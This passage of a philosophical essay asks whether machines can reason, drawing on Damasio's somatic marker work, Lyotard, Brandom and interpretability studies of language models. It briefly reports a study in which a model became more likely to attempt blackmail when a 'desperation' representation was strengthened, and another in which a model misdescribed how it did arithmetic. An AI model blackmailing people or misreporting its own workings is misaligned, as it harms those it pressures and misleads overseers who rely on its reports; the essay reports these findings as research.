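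Such a machine would also not have to reason, any more than *E. coli* does. Suppose two robots work through the same proof that there are infinitely many primes, but only one has to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts. The enactivist can say that only this robot has anything at stake. But its stake is in energy and spare parts, and unless its supply of them depends on getting proofs right, it has no more reason than the other robot to care whether its proof is sound.

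## Damasio's patients and the claim that reasoning needs emotion

A robot with nothing at stake might still prove theorems, but people also use reasoning to decide what to do. The neurologist Antonio Damasio is known for studying patients who could think clearly about a decision and still make it badly. He linked the problem to a loss of emotion, and many readers have taken his work to show that reasoning depends on feeling. If they are right, a machine that feels nothing cannot reason, even if it is good at logic.

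### Elliot

The patient Damasio calls Elliot had a wife, children and a successful career in business. In his thirties he developed a brain tumour the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it, along with frontal lobe tissue it had damaged. Most of the lost tissue was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the front of the brain. After the operation, Elliot could still speak, move and remember normally, and his IQ was in the superior range.

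His life nevertheless fell apart. At work, he would stop sorting a client's documents to spend the day reading one of them, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost his job, then lost his savings in a business venture friends had warned him against, and divorced twice. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, quote an early report that he could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

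Elliot passed the tests that usually reveal frontal lobe damage, though Damasio had expected him to fail. In one, he had to sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. In another, he had to make estimates, such as the number of giraffes in New York City, which people have to work out from scattered facts about zoos. He also gave sensible answers to moral problems. When asked about a psychiatrist who refuses to treat a man who survived a shipwreck by killing his companion for food, Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat the patient and not to judge him. According to *Descartes Error*, a set of lecture notes on Damasio's book about the case, Elliot could also think of options, predict their consequences and match means to ends.

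Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot described his misfortunes as calmly as a spectator. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said such things had once stirred strong emotions in him but no longer did.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed that Elliot's emotional loss explained his bad decisions. A somatic ("bodily") marker is a signal, based on past bodily reactions, that marks an option as good or bad. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) presents the hypothesis in roughly these steps.

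1. Someone lends money to a charming stranger and never sees it again. The loss produces an emotional reaction in the body, such as a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state.
3. When another charming stranger asks for a loan, the person recalls relevant facts and imagines what might happen. The stored link reactivates the bodily state, or just the brain activity that would normally register it.
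4. The reactivated state marks the imagined outcome as bad.
5. The person quickly rejects some options and pays more attention to others, which leaves few enough to compare by reasoning.

Damasio argues that without markers, the options seem about equally good, and the person has to compare them all by logic alone. This is slow and often goes wrong, as it did with Elliot and the restaurants.

The hypothesis requires less feeling than its reputation suggests. Damasio thinks the brain can act as if a bodily change had happened when it hasn't, and he thinks this may be more common than an actual change in the body. A marker can also influence a choice without the person noticing, for example through the release of dopamine, a chemical that affects how nerve cells respond.

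Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and which stage of a decision they affect.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group needed a laboratory test that patients like Elliot would fail. In the Iowa gambling task, each player starts with a $2,000 loan in play money and draws cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The game stops after 100 cards, but the players do not know this in advance. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, which add up as follows.

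| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Damasio describes an early experiment with 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks and had settled on C and D by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

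Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then published *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), a study of ten healthy people and six patients. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and stopped the game at intervals to ask the players what they knew about it. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to choose well and to show a skin response when about to draw from a bad deck. On average, they had a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. Three of them never managed to explain it but still chose well.

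The patients' skin responded after they lost money, but never before a risky draw. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases normally guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without these biases, knowledge may not be enough to choose well.

### What the players knew

The claim about healthy players depends on how well the questions revealed what the players knew. In the 1997 study, the experimenters asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) gave these questions to 20 students and a more detailed questionnaire to another 20. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and say which deck they would choose if they could use only one.

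Maia and McClelland also counted a deck as good if it had paid well in that student's own experience so far, because decks A and B pay better at first. On this measure, most students who answered the detailed questions could identify one of the two best decks as early as card 20. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly all those who chose well could give figures that justified their choice. The students who answered the original questions seemed to know much less, and their results matched the statistically significant findings of 1997. This suggests that the original questions had missed much of what players knew.

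Maia and McClelland claim only to have shown that the results can be explained without unconscious biases, not to have ruled those biases out. The skin responses may also reflect risk rather than a warning that the deck is bad. In the original game, the bad decks have bigger swings between winning and losing. When Tomb and colleagues gave the bigger swings to the good decks, players had stronger skin responses before drawing from the good ones.

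Difficulty changing an established response might instead explain the patients' choices. Decks A and B look better at first, so a player has to abandon an early preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They said that their hypothesis concerns emotion-related signals, conscious or not, and that players can have these signals as well as conscious knowledge. They added that the main support for the hypothesis came from patients with largely intact intelligence but impaired emotional reactions, who could understand a situation well and still decide badly. They also argued that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon an old response, and that this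 signal is a somatic marker.

This reply is right about the patients, whose failure remains puzzling however much healthy players know. But it does not show that the signal the patients lack is emotional. In a rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions. A signal about an option's value could take this route without producing a bodily reaction. Damage to the relevant parts of the striatum also makes it hard to change a learned response. If any signal that stops an action counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis becomes very hard to test.

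Later reviewers were cautious about the somatic marker hypothesis. In 2006 Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence called it an elegant theory that needed more evidence to remain tenable. Linquist and Bartol concluded that the patients could probably still generate and evaluate options. They suspect that the damage affects an earlier stage, noticing that a decision is needed, or a later one, acting on a decision already made. A more recent review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, discusses somatic markers alongside cognitive explanations and notes that the hypothesis never denied that cognition plays a role.

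### Inferring and choosing

Philosophers distinguish theoretical reasoning, which is about what is true and ends in a belief, from practical reasoning, which is about what to do and ends in a decision or, for Aristotle, an action. Someone who concludes that the streets are wet and then decides to wear boots has reasoned first theoretically and then practically.

Elliot's damage affected his practical reasoning far more than his theoretical reasoning. His case suggests that people need something like emotion to choose well, but it counts against the claim that they need normal emotional responses to draw conclusions. Even his practical reasoning was good when the question was hypothetical, such as what the psychiatrist should do, but he had trouble when he had to act on an answer himself.

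The Scottish philosopher David Hume would have expected a gap like this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person can work out that boots will keep her feet dry, but this gives her no motive to wear them unless she wants dry feet. Hume's term "passion" covers such wants, and he thought reason could only serve the passions. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant disagree, holding that recognising a duty can be enough to move a person to do it.

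Elliot's case cannot settle the dispute between Hume and the Kantians. It seems to support Hume, because Elliot could recognise duties and plans without acting on them. According to the early report that Linquist and Bartol quote, he also seemed to have nothing to set him going when he woke up. But a person with no passions would presumably do nothing, whereas Elliot started businesses, married again and collected junk. He had wants, but they no longer fitted together into a life he could manage. A Kantian can also explain the case by saying that brain damage interfered with a motive that reason would normally have supplied.

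A defender of emotion could reply that theoretical reasoning also involves choices. A mathematician has to find a problem worth starting, decide which facts are relevant and know when to stop. Damasio suggests that markers help with this by strengthening attention and working memory. The afternoon Elliot spent deciding how to sort documents shows what can happen when someone fails to stop. But answering the question about giraffes also required him to select relevant facts and know when to stop, and he did this normally. The difference may be that someone else had set the question and was waiting for an answer. If so, emotion matters more for starting and stopping work on a question than for the inferences in between.

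Elliot also had some capacity for emotion. Patients with similar damage showed normal skin responses to loud noises, and to disturbing pictures when they described the pictures aloud. Elliot had lived with ordinary emotions for more than thirty years before the tumour. His case therefore cannot show that a being that had never had an emotion could reason, just as the case of a person who loses every sense in an accident cannot show that a being born without senses could think.

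### Valuing without feeling

Valuing one option over another here means ranking it higher in a way that guides action. This need not involve any feeling. Hume described "calm" passions, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel, and Damasio's unnoticed markers are similar. So choosing might need emotion only because it needs valuation, which a machine could perhaps do with numbers.

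A program could play the gambling task by storing an estimated value for each deck and updating it after every card:

new value = old value + w × (latest result − old value)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the latest card counts. Suppose two programs, the first with a w of 0.1 and the second with a w of 0.9, both value deck B at $100 after a run of wins. The next card brings the $1,250 penalty along with the usual $100, a net loss of $1,150. The first program's value for the deck falls to −$25, and the second's falls to −$1,025. If each program then tries the deck twice more and wins $100 both times, the first will value it at about −$1 and the second at about $89. Since the good decks earn an average of $25 a card, the second program will go back to deck B.

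The patients' behaviour was somewhat like this. Bechara and colleagues report that the patients left a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players did. They also cite an analysis by Julie Stout, based on a mathematical model of learning, in which the patients' choices depended more on the latest outcome than on the whole record of outcomes.

In this game, the stored number does what Damasio thinks a marker does. It summarizes an option's past gains and losses and influences the next choice. It has this role only because the program uses it to choose. A spreadsheet could contain the same averages without valuing anything. Similarly, some of the patients could say which decks were bad, but this knowledge didn't guide their choices.

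Life is harder than the game because its choices aren't all measured in dollars. Elliot had to weigh his job against his marriage and his friends' warnings. A machine in his position would need some way to compare them, whether or not such values can originate only in living things. Emotions also do more than rank options. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person looks for a way out, while an angry person looks for someone to blame. A single number can't represent that difference, but a machine could have several internal states that affected its attention and actions in different ways.

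A substitute for emotion would not have to copy all of emotion's effects. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that emotions can lead to bad decisions, and that patients with ventromedial damage do better than healthy people in certain tasks. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust can interfere with choices in the gambling task even when it has nothing to do with them.

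### Emotion-like states in language models

Researchers have looked for states of this kind inside language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Ala Tak and colleagues studied how models infer what a person in a described situation would feel. They found much of the relevant information in particular parts of the models. They also altered the internal states that represented appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as how pleasant it was or who was responsible for it. The emotions the models attributed to people then changed as psychological theory predicts. This shows that the states affected the models' conclusions about emotion, but it does not show that the models had emotions, because inferring that someone is afraid does not require being afraid.

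The AI company Anthropic went further in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found internal representations of emotions such as desperation and calm. Strengthening or weakening these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved in tests. For example, the model was more likely to attempt blackmail when they strengthened the representation of desperation, and less likely when they strengthened that of calm. The researchers call such states "functional emotions" and say their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

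Like somatic markers, these representations influence behavior whether or not anything is felt. But a person's markers come from that person's own experience, while a model learns much of what it represents about desperation from text about desperate people. Its representation of desperation may become active because the model is predicting how a desperate character would behave, rather than because its own prospects are bad.

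The results also do not show that the model needs these states to infer. Researchers could test this by suppressing the states and giving the model a proof to complete and a long project to manage. If it could still complete the proof but kept abandoning the project for side issues, it would be in much the same position as Elliot.

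## Lyotard and Negarestani on moving thought out of the living body

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard asked what a machine would need for thought to survive the end of all life on Earth. His essay "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?" appeared in French in 1988 and is the first chapter of his book *The Inhuman* (1991). It is a conversation between "He", who talks like an engineer, and "She", who talks like a philosopher, though "He" eventually makes some of her points.

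### "He": software that needs new hardware

"He" begins by saying that the sun is a little past the middle of its life and will explode in 4.5 billion years. Ashley Woodward (2012), in *The End of Time*, corrects the astronomy: the sun has about five billion years left and will swell into a red giant instead of exploding, though this would also burn up the Earth.

Lyotard argues that when a person dies, other people can think about the death, and even a nuclear war might leave someone to describe it, but nobody will be left to think about the death of the sun. Philosophers who treat their questions as endless are therefore relying on something that will end.

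1. Human thought depends on language, which can refer to itself and so lets people reason about their own reasoning.
2. Language is like software and the body is like its hardware. To think, a person has to breathe and eat.
3. The death of the sun will destroy this hardware.
4. Therefore thought will end unless it can run on hardware that does not depend on life on Earth.

"Without a body" here means without a living human body. The new thinker would still need hardware and a source of energy available elsewhere in the universe. He sees no deep obstacle to this, because he regards even microscopic algae as technical devices that filter information, store it and use it to keep themselves going, and human beings as more complicated devices of the same sort. His position is a form of multiple realisability, the view that different physical materials can support the same kind of thought, but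 he adds that thought has to move to new hardware before the sun dies.

The comparison with software is less exact than it sounds. A dictionary and a grammar book contain much of a language, but they don't think. The ability to use language would have to leave the Earth, and nobody can copy that from a person the way they copy a file.

Ray Brassier, a philosopher whom Woodward discusses, objects that moving thought to new hardware would only postpone its end, since the universe itself will eventually run down. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that thought will last for ever, but it doesn't affect whether thought could leave the living body at all.

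"He" then turns against his own proposal, drawing on the American philosopher and artificial intelligence critic Hubert Dreyfus. People can work with vague information. They notice what matters without first listing everything that might, and they often find the rule for what they are doing only afterwards. The mind explores a subject much as the eye explores a scene. "He" concludes that thought needs a body to keep it running and also works much like bodily perception, and that a machine meant to do more than logic should be modelled on the body.

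Some of this argument has dated. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, a recent commentary, points out that his description of human thought now fits machine learning rather well. It mentions AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Go board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible configurations, far too many to check, so the program had to learn which moves were worth considering. So in Go, picking out what matters without a complete inventory does not require a living body. But the rules and what counts as winning were settled in advance, so AlphaGo never had to work out what game it was playing. That problem is closer to the one Dreyfus had in mind.

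### "She": seeing, suffering and desire

"She" accepts the comparison with sight and takes it further. Someone who looks at a house sees one side of it, expects there to be others, and can always walk round it and find that they were wrong. Seeing never produces a complete description, and "She" says that writing and thinking don't either. For her, a machine would have to be "in its data just as the eye is in the visual field", and reproducing the results of seeing or writing would not be enough.

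She next argues that thinking hurts. People are comfortable thinking within what they and others have already thought. To think something new, they have to hold back the ready answer and wait, with no rule to specify what they are waiting for. She compares this to how a Japanese warrior-artist must empty mind and body before drawing the right shape with a brush. If nothing in machines' memories made them uncomfortable, she asks, "why would they ever start thinking?"

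Finally, human bodies are sexed. For "She", sexual difference is the model of an incompleteness in minds and bodies that nobody can remove. It produces desire, which keeps thought going. The machines that leave the Earth would have to carry this difference with them, or they would escape the sun but still run down in some other way.

### Description or requirement?

Woodward argues that Lyotard doesn't endorse the story about the sun, but tells it as persuasively as he can in order to resist it. In later versions Lyotard calls it a fable, and in one of them the speaker is "the system", his name for a society that values technical development above everything else. According to Woodward, Lyotard leaves open what artificial bodies will be able to do, and says what they *must* be able to do if they are to preserve what is valuable in human thought.

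Something may be needed to make thought worth preserving without being needed for reasoning. If a ship left the Earth carrying only a program that proved theorems, "She" could rightly complain that most of what mattered had stayed behind, but this would not show that the program failed to reason. But she sometimes makes a stronger claim, about thought itself, as when she calls suffering the mark of true thought, so each of her points needs checking.

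Her point about sight describes something most reasoning about the world does require. A detective who could not treat the case as unfinished or change her mind when a new witness appeared would be reasoning badly, if at all. But this requirement concerns how a thinker handles incomplete information, and eyes are only one source of that. Someone who works on prime numbers, for example, also has more to examine than she has examined so far.

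Suffering is harder to assess. Roderick (2025), in *Suffering Thinking Machines*, defends Lyotard by arguing that analogies depend on suffering. When he asked ChatGPT how a refrigerator is like an integer, it replied that both are containers holding constant values. He admits the answer was at least as good as his own would have been. But he thinks a true thinking machine would have to feel itself waiting among the possible connections, and ChatGPT replied without hesitating.

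A lack of hesitation is weak evidence, since a person who hears rain and concludes that the streets are wet doesn't hesitate either. Roderick also cites an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother 79% of the time but, given her name, could identify her son only 33% of the time. He takes this to show that the model does not live in a stretch of time that connects the two questions. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the same researchers found that models could reverse such a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure was one of recall. People have milder versions of it, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards.

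"She" makes a stronger argument when she asks why a machine would start thinking. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* calls this point perhaps her most compelling. But as Elliot's case suggested, what prompts a thinker to begin may not be part of the inferences that follow, even if discomfort with existing ideas drives most original work. A machine could also register that its ideas had failed, and keep the question open, without feeling anything. "She" could reply that this would not be suffering, and she may be right, but she would then be requiring the machine to be conscious.

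Her claim about sexual difference is the weakest of the three if she means it as a requirement. She gives no reason why the incompleteness behind thought has to be sexual, when ignorance and mortality are also forms of incompleteness that no one escapes. She might answer that sexual difference is unconscious and goes deeper than any particular desire, but then it is hard to say what a thinker without it would be unable to do.

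### The space of reasons

Both of Lyotard's speakers look for thought in the relation between one thinker and its surroundings, while a different tradition looks for it in what thinkers owe one another. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can ask others to do the same, rather than describing an episode inside her. A thermometer responds to heat as reliably as a person who says "It's hot in here", but it makes no sense to ask the thermometer for its reasons.

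Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of meaning, called inferentialism, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On this theory, a claim's meaning depends on its place in reasoning: what would entitle someone to make it, what else it commits her to, and what it rules out. A parrot might learn to squawk "red" at red things as accurately as any person, but it would not be saying that anything is red, because it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet" or as excluding "green".

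Suppose Ana has told Ben she is taking her sister to the museum next Monday. Today is also a Monday, and Ben suggests that the two of them go now. Ana's position then changes step by step as they talk.

| What happens | What Ana is committed to | What she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| She says that the museum is closed today | That they cannot see its paintings today | The claim stands unless Ben questions it |
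| Ben asks how she knows | The same | She owes him a reason |
| She says that it always closes on Mondays | Also that it will be closed next Monday | Her first claim again, if Ben accepts the reason |
| Ben reminds her about her sister | Both that the museum will be closed next Monday and that she will visit it then | Not both of these |

Ana now has to do something. She can change her plans, or say that the museum makes an exception next week. She can also withdraw what she said about Mondays, but then she needs another reason for thinking the museum is closed today.

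When she gave her reason, she became committed to the museum being closed next Monday, though neither she nor Ben had noticed yet. She may not have been thinking about next Monday at all then, so her commitment is not an event in her head. Such an event probably follows a few seconds later, when she remembers her sister and realises what she has said.

Brandom calls this tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping". Ben and Ana each keep a score for the other, and they may disagree about what either of them has to accept. There is no official score. Whether the museum is open doesn't depend on their scores, and they can find out by walking there.

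Brandom's account concerns the inferences that speakers *ought* to accept, whether or not they are disposed to make them. This lets him easily describe mistakes, which were a problem for Ross's adding machine. The woman who never carries has committed herself to the rules of addition by claiming to add, and other people can correct her by those rules. Kripke's sceptic could still ask which rules they are, because a whole community has also given only a finite number of answers. Brandom thinks any account of a practice has to include what counts as correct in it, and that a list of what people do is no substitute, so he doesn't try to derive the rules from the answers. Ross could rightly complain that this leaves the definiteness of addition unexplained, but his own account doesn't explain it either.

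### Negarestani's automata

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani applies these ideas to machines. In "What Is Philosophy?", a two-part essay in e-flux, he treats thinking as an activity made up of many abilities, such as perceiving, deliberating, and forming beliefs about things that are not present. Each ability has a role and mechanisms that carry it out, which he calls its realisers. He argues that the more we learn about both, the better we can understand how something other than a human might have the ability. An engineer might copy the human mechanism, simulate it, or find a different one that plays the same role.

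On this view, thinking happened to begin in biology, and it is dogmatic to conclude that thought is biological by nature. Negarestani still wants engineers to study the natural history of thought, to find out which bodily constraints matter and which they can drop. He also allows that a social system might realise some of the abilities, so the new thinker need not be a single device.

The argument shows that nobody can assume in advance that thinking must stay in living things, but it can't show that every ability will turn out to have another realiser. Negarestani also makes the much stronger claim that a thought which understands itself is obliged to try to build artificial versions of itself. He explains such projects with Sellars's idea of a recipe, which has the form "if one wants to make this, then in these circumstances one ought to do that". But a recipe of this form doesn't oblige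 anyone to make the thing. For that, Negarestani needs the further premise that the self-determination of thought is an end in itself, and someone can accept everything he says about abilities and realisers without accepting this premise.

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani imagines building a thinker, starting with a simple automaton that can sense its surroundings and react to them. It keeps traces of what it has sensed and has some grasp of the order of events, but it cannot yet make a claim. It needs language to do that, and it can only have language if there are other automata. In a community of them, a signal can come to have rules for its use. One automaton can make a claim that another questions, and both have to keep track of what follows. They acquire concepts by learning to make these moves, much as Ana has the concept *closed* partly because she knows what follows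 from something being closed.

Sellars's account of how children learn a language suggests that an automaton could join in before it understood the rules. Adults who know the rules praise and correct a child until her speech follows the right patterns, though she can't state any of the rules herself. At this stage the rules specify how the child's speech ought to be, and the adults have to act on them. Later she starts to correct her own speech, then her little brother's, and by then she is a full participant. This account doesn't depend on what the child is made of, but it does depend on her being able to take over the correcting, which is a good test for the automata too.

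Participants in such a practice can also change its rules. Roderick recounts an example of Lyotard's in which an editor challenges someone to name a masterpiece that every editor has rejected. While public recognition is the only accepted proof, nobody can meet the challenge, because such a book would be unknown, and anyone who did know of one could not show that it was a masterpiece. If people started to accept other kinds of evidence, someone could defend a claim that a rejected book is a masterpiece. "She" worried that machines would only rearrange what they had already stored. In the rationalists' terms, her worry is that they would never notice a claim that the present rules left them no way to make. Negarestani accepts that machines must be able to notice such claims, because he wants his automata to be able to revise their concepts and aims, but he does not think they would have to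 be in pain to do so.

### Do the participants have to be alive?

The American philosopher John Haugeland said the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. Enactivists likewise hold that only a living thing can care whether it meets a standard. Human practices of giving reasons developed among animals that could go hungry, feel ashamed or be driven out of the group. Without these vulnerabilities, the automata are only manipulating symbols.

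Brandom gives a partial reply. He imagines a community in which only people who show a certain kind of leaf may enter a particular hut. The others might beat trespassers with sticks, or they might bar them from the weekly festival. In the second case, the penalty for breaking one rule is a loss of standing under another, so a sanction need not be a physical harm. Ben sanctions Ana in this way when he stops taking her word about the museum.

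Haugeland could answer that missing the festival is a penalty only for someone who wanted to go. This seems right. If an automaton lost its entitlement to a claim and carried on exactly as before, the loss would be only an entry in a table. So the objection shows that a participant needs aims that its standing can help or hinder, but not that it must be able to die. Those aims might be norms grounded in survival, or they might be something like settling a question, which an automaton could pursue by dropping a discredited claim and looking for a better one.

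### Whose commitments are they?

A parking machine prints a ticket that entitles a driver to stay until noon. If a warden fines her at eleven, she complains to the council. The machine printed the ticket but promised nothing. A sceptic can say that all machine commitments are like this and exist only because people choose to treat the output as a claim. This resembles Boghossian's point that people hold the designers or users responsible, never the machine.

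Ana's commitments also depend on other people, but unlike the parking machine, she holds Ben to his commitments in return. This difference is central for Brandom, who distinguishes a thing that has commitments only because outsiders interpret it that way from a community whose members interpret one another. If Negarestani's automata questioned each other's claims and withdrew their own when they could not defend them, their standing would not come from us, any more than the standing of people in a distant village does. A single machine among people could go some way towards this by keeping its own score. It might correctly point out that its user had contradicted herself, or reject a commitment she had wrongly attributed to it.

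The sceptic can still ask whether the automata really hold each other to anything. Treating a claim as unjustified already seems to be a kind of thinking. If the automata can do that, the practice did not give them thought, and if they can't, one register is merely changing another. Brandom would say that treating something as incorrect starts as something people do, such as turning a person away from the hut, and that they can do it before they can think *that was incorrect*. Machines can do things of this sort too. Ross would deny that enough of them, organised in the right way, amount to holding someone to a reason, and nothing in the account of the practice forces him to agree.

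### Reasoning as a standing

For Sellars, Brandom and Negarestani, a change in a brain or a circuit is an inference because of its place in a practice, where it is judged against some claims, supports others, and can be challenged. Reasoning therefore has the same kind of existence as a signature on a lease. The ink is a signature because of what landlords, tenants and courts do with such marks. Nothing in its chemistry makes it one, and a chemical analysis of the page could not show when the rent is due.

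This view still allows for inner events. Sellars thought that people have silent thoughts, which we understand on the model of spoken claims. Ana's sudden realisation about her sister is one such thought, and it happens at a fairly definite time. It counts as drawing a conclusion because she is recognising something to which she was already committed. The same flash of activity would not be that inference in someone who had made no claims about museums and could defend none.

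The view seems to exclude the piping plover, and Brandom accepts that animals without language do not reason in his sense. It may also exclude Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never had anyone to talk to. A person alone on an island is a lesser problem, since she learned to reason among others and could rejoin them. But if the pure thinker repaired a gap in its proof about primes, it would have questioned a claim and restored its entitlement to that claim without anyone else. If that is reasoning, answering to reasons may be part of what reasoning is, and human beings may need other reasoners only to learn how to do it.

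## A language model working through a problem

Negarestani's automata and Chalmers's pure thinker are imaginary, but some existing language models write out long arguments, notice mistakes in them and try again. These models are also unusually easy to inspect. Researchers can record every number a model computes while it works on a problem, and can change some of those numbers partway through to see whether it reaches a different conclusion.

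### One token at a time

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" stands for. Other layers process the information at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer does, stay the same throughout.

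Writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal states at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. When the researchers altered these states, the line became likely to end differently. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

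A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before producing a token. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Each result becomes part of the text the model reads when it produces the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal have proved that models of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer immediately.

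Developers now train models to use such chains well. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual stages. A model first learns to imitate worked solutions written by people. Developers then reward it for solutions that human judges prefer, or for correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

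A chain of thought can improve a model's answers even when its content is meaningless. Kempt and Lavie cite a study in which filler tokens worked as well as written steps on some tasks, though the model failed when it had neither. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cites another in which chains that made no sense still improved performance. The extra tokens may have helped only by allowing the model more computation. A better score therefore doesn't show that a model followed the steps it wrote.

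### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model wrote no intermediate steps. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might just have learned that "Austin" tends to follow words like these.

To find out, the researchers built a second model that approximately reproduced the first one's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their findings by altering the original model.

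| What the researchers did | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Austin" |
| Suppressed the features for Dallas | The capitals of other states |
| Suppressed the features for naming a capital | Words that were not capitals |
| Replaced the features for Texas with those for California | "Sacramento" |

In the last result, the prompt still mentioned Dallas but the model gave the capital of California, so it must have been using its representation of the state to find the capital. The researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was both working from city to state to capital and taking a shortcut to the answer.

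Later studies support the two-step account in other cases. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated much of the analysis and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they switched off a group of neurons associated with Dallas and Texas, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a group that promoted the names of capitals, the model answered "Texas", as if it had completed only the first step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions of this form, half about American states and half about countries. An automated method found a representation of the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and people found it in two of the other three.

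This evidence has limits. After Arora and colleagues switched off the Dallas and Texas neurons, "Austin" was still the most likely answer, perhaps because the model used a shortcut or because other neurons carried the same information. Finding a representation of Texas doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are among the successes.

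The Dallas case could also be two acts of remembering, with no reasoning in between. A medical example from the same study is closer to weighing evidence. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word was not in the prompt. Features for gallbladder disease, which could explain some of the same symptoms, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, a common sign of gallbladder disease.

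One would expect this from something that was comparing two explanations and had lost the better one. It goes well beyond the rain program's single rule, but it doesn't show whether the model took the symptoms to support its choice, as Boghossian's taking condition requires. One could investigate that by telling the model that the patient had been taking a drug that causes high blood pressure, and checking whether it relied less on the blood pressure and could explain why.

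### Adding 36 and 59

The same model adds 36 and 59 by combining the results of separate pathways. One pathway estimates the answer as about 92. Another uses only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers "95". The method is reliable as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

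When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from text. But the researchers traced how it had produced "95" in this conversation and found the same two pathways as before. Its training did not require its explanations of arithmetic to match how it did arithmetic.

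People can also be wrong about how they reached a conclusion. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), most of what a person's brain does while reading a sentence is invisible to that person. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality. A false account of how someone reached a conclusion therefore doesn't show that they failed to reason, but the model's explanation is still poor evidence that it carried the 1.

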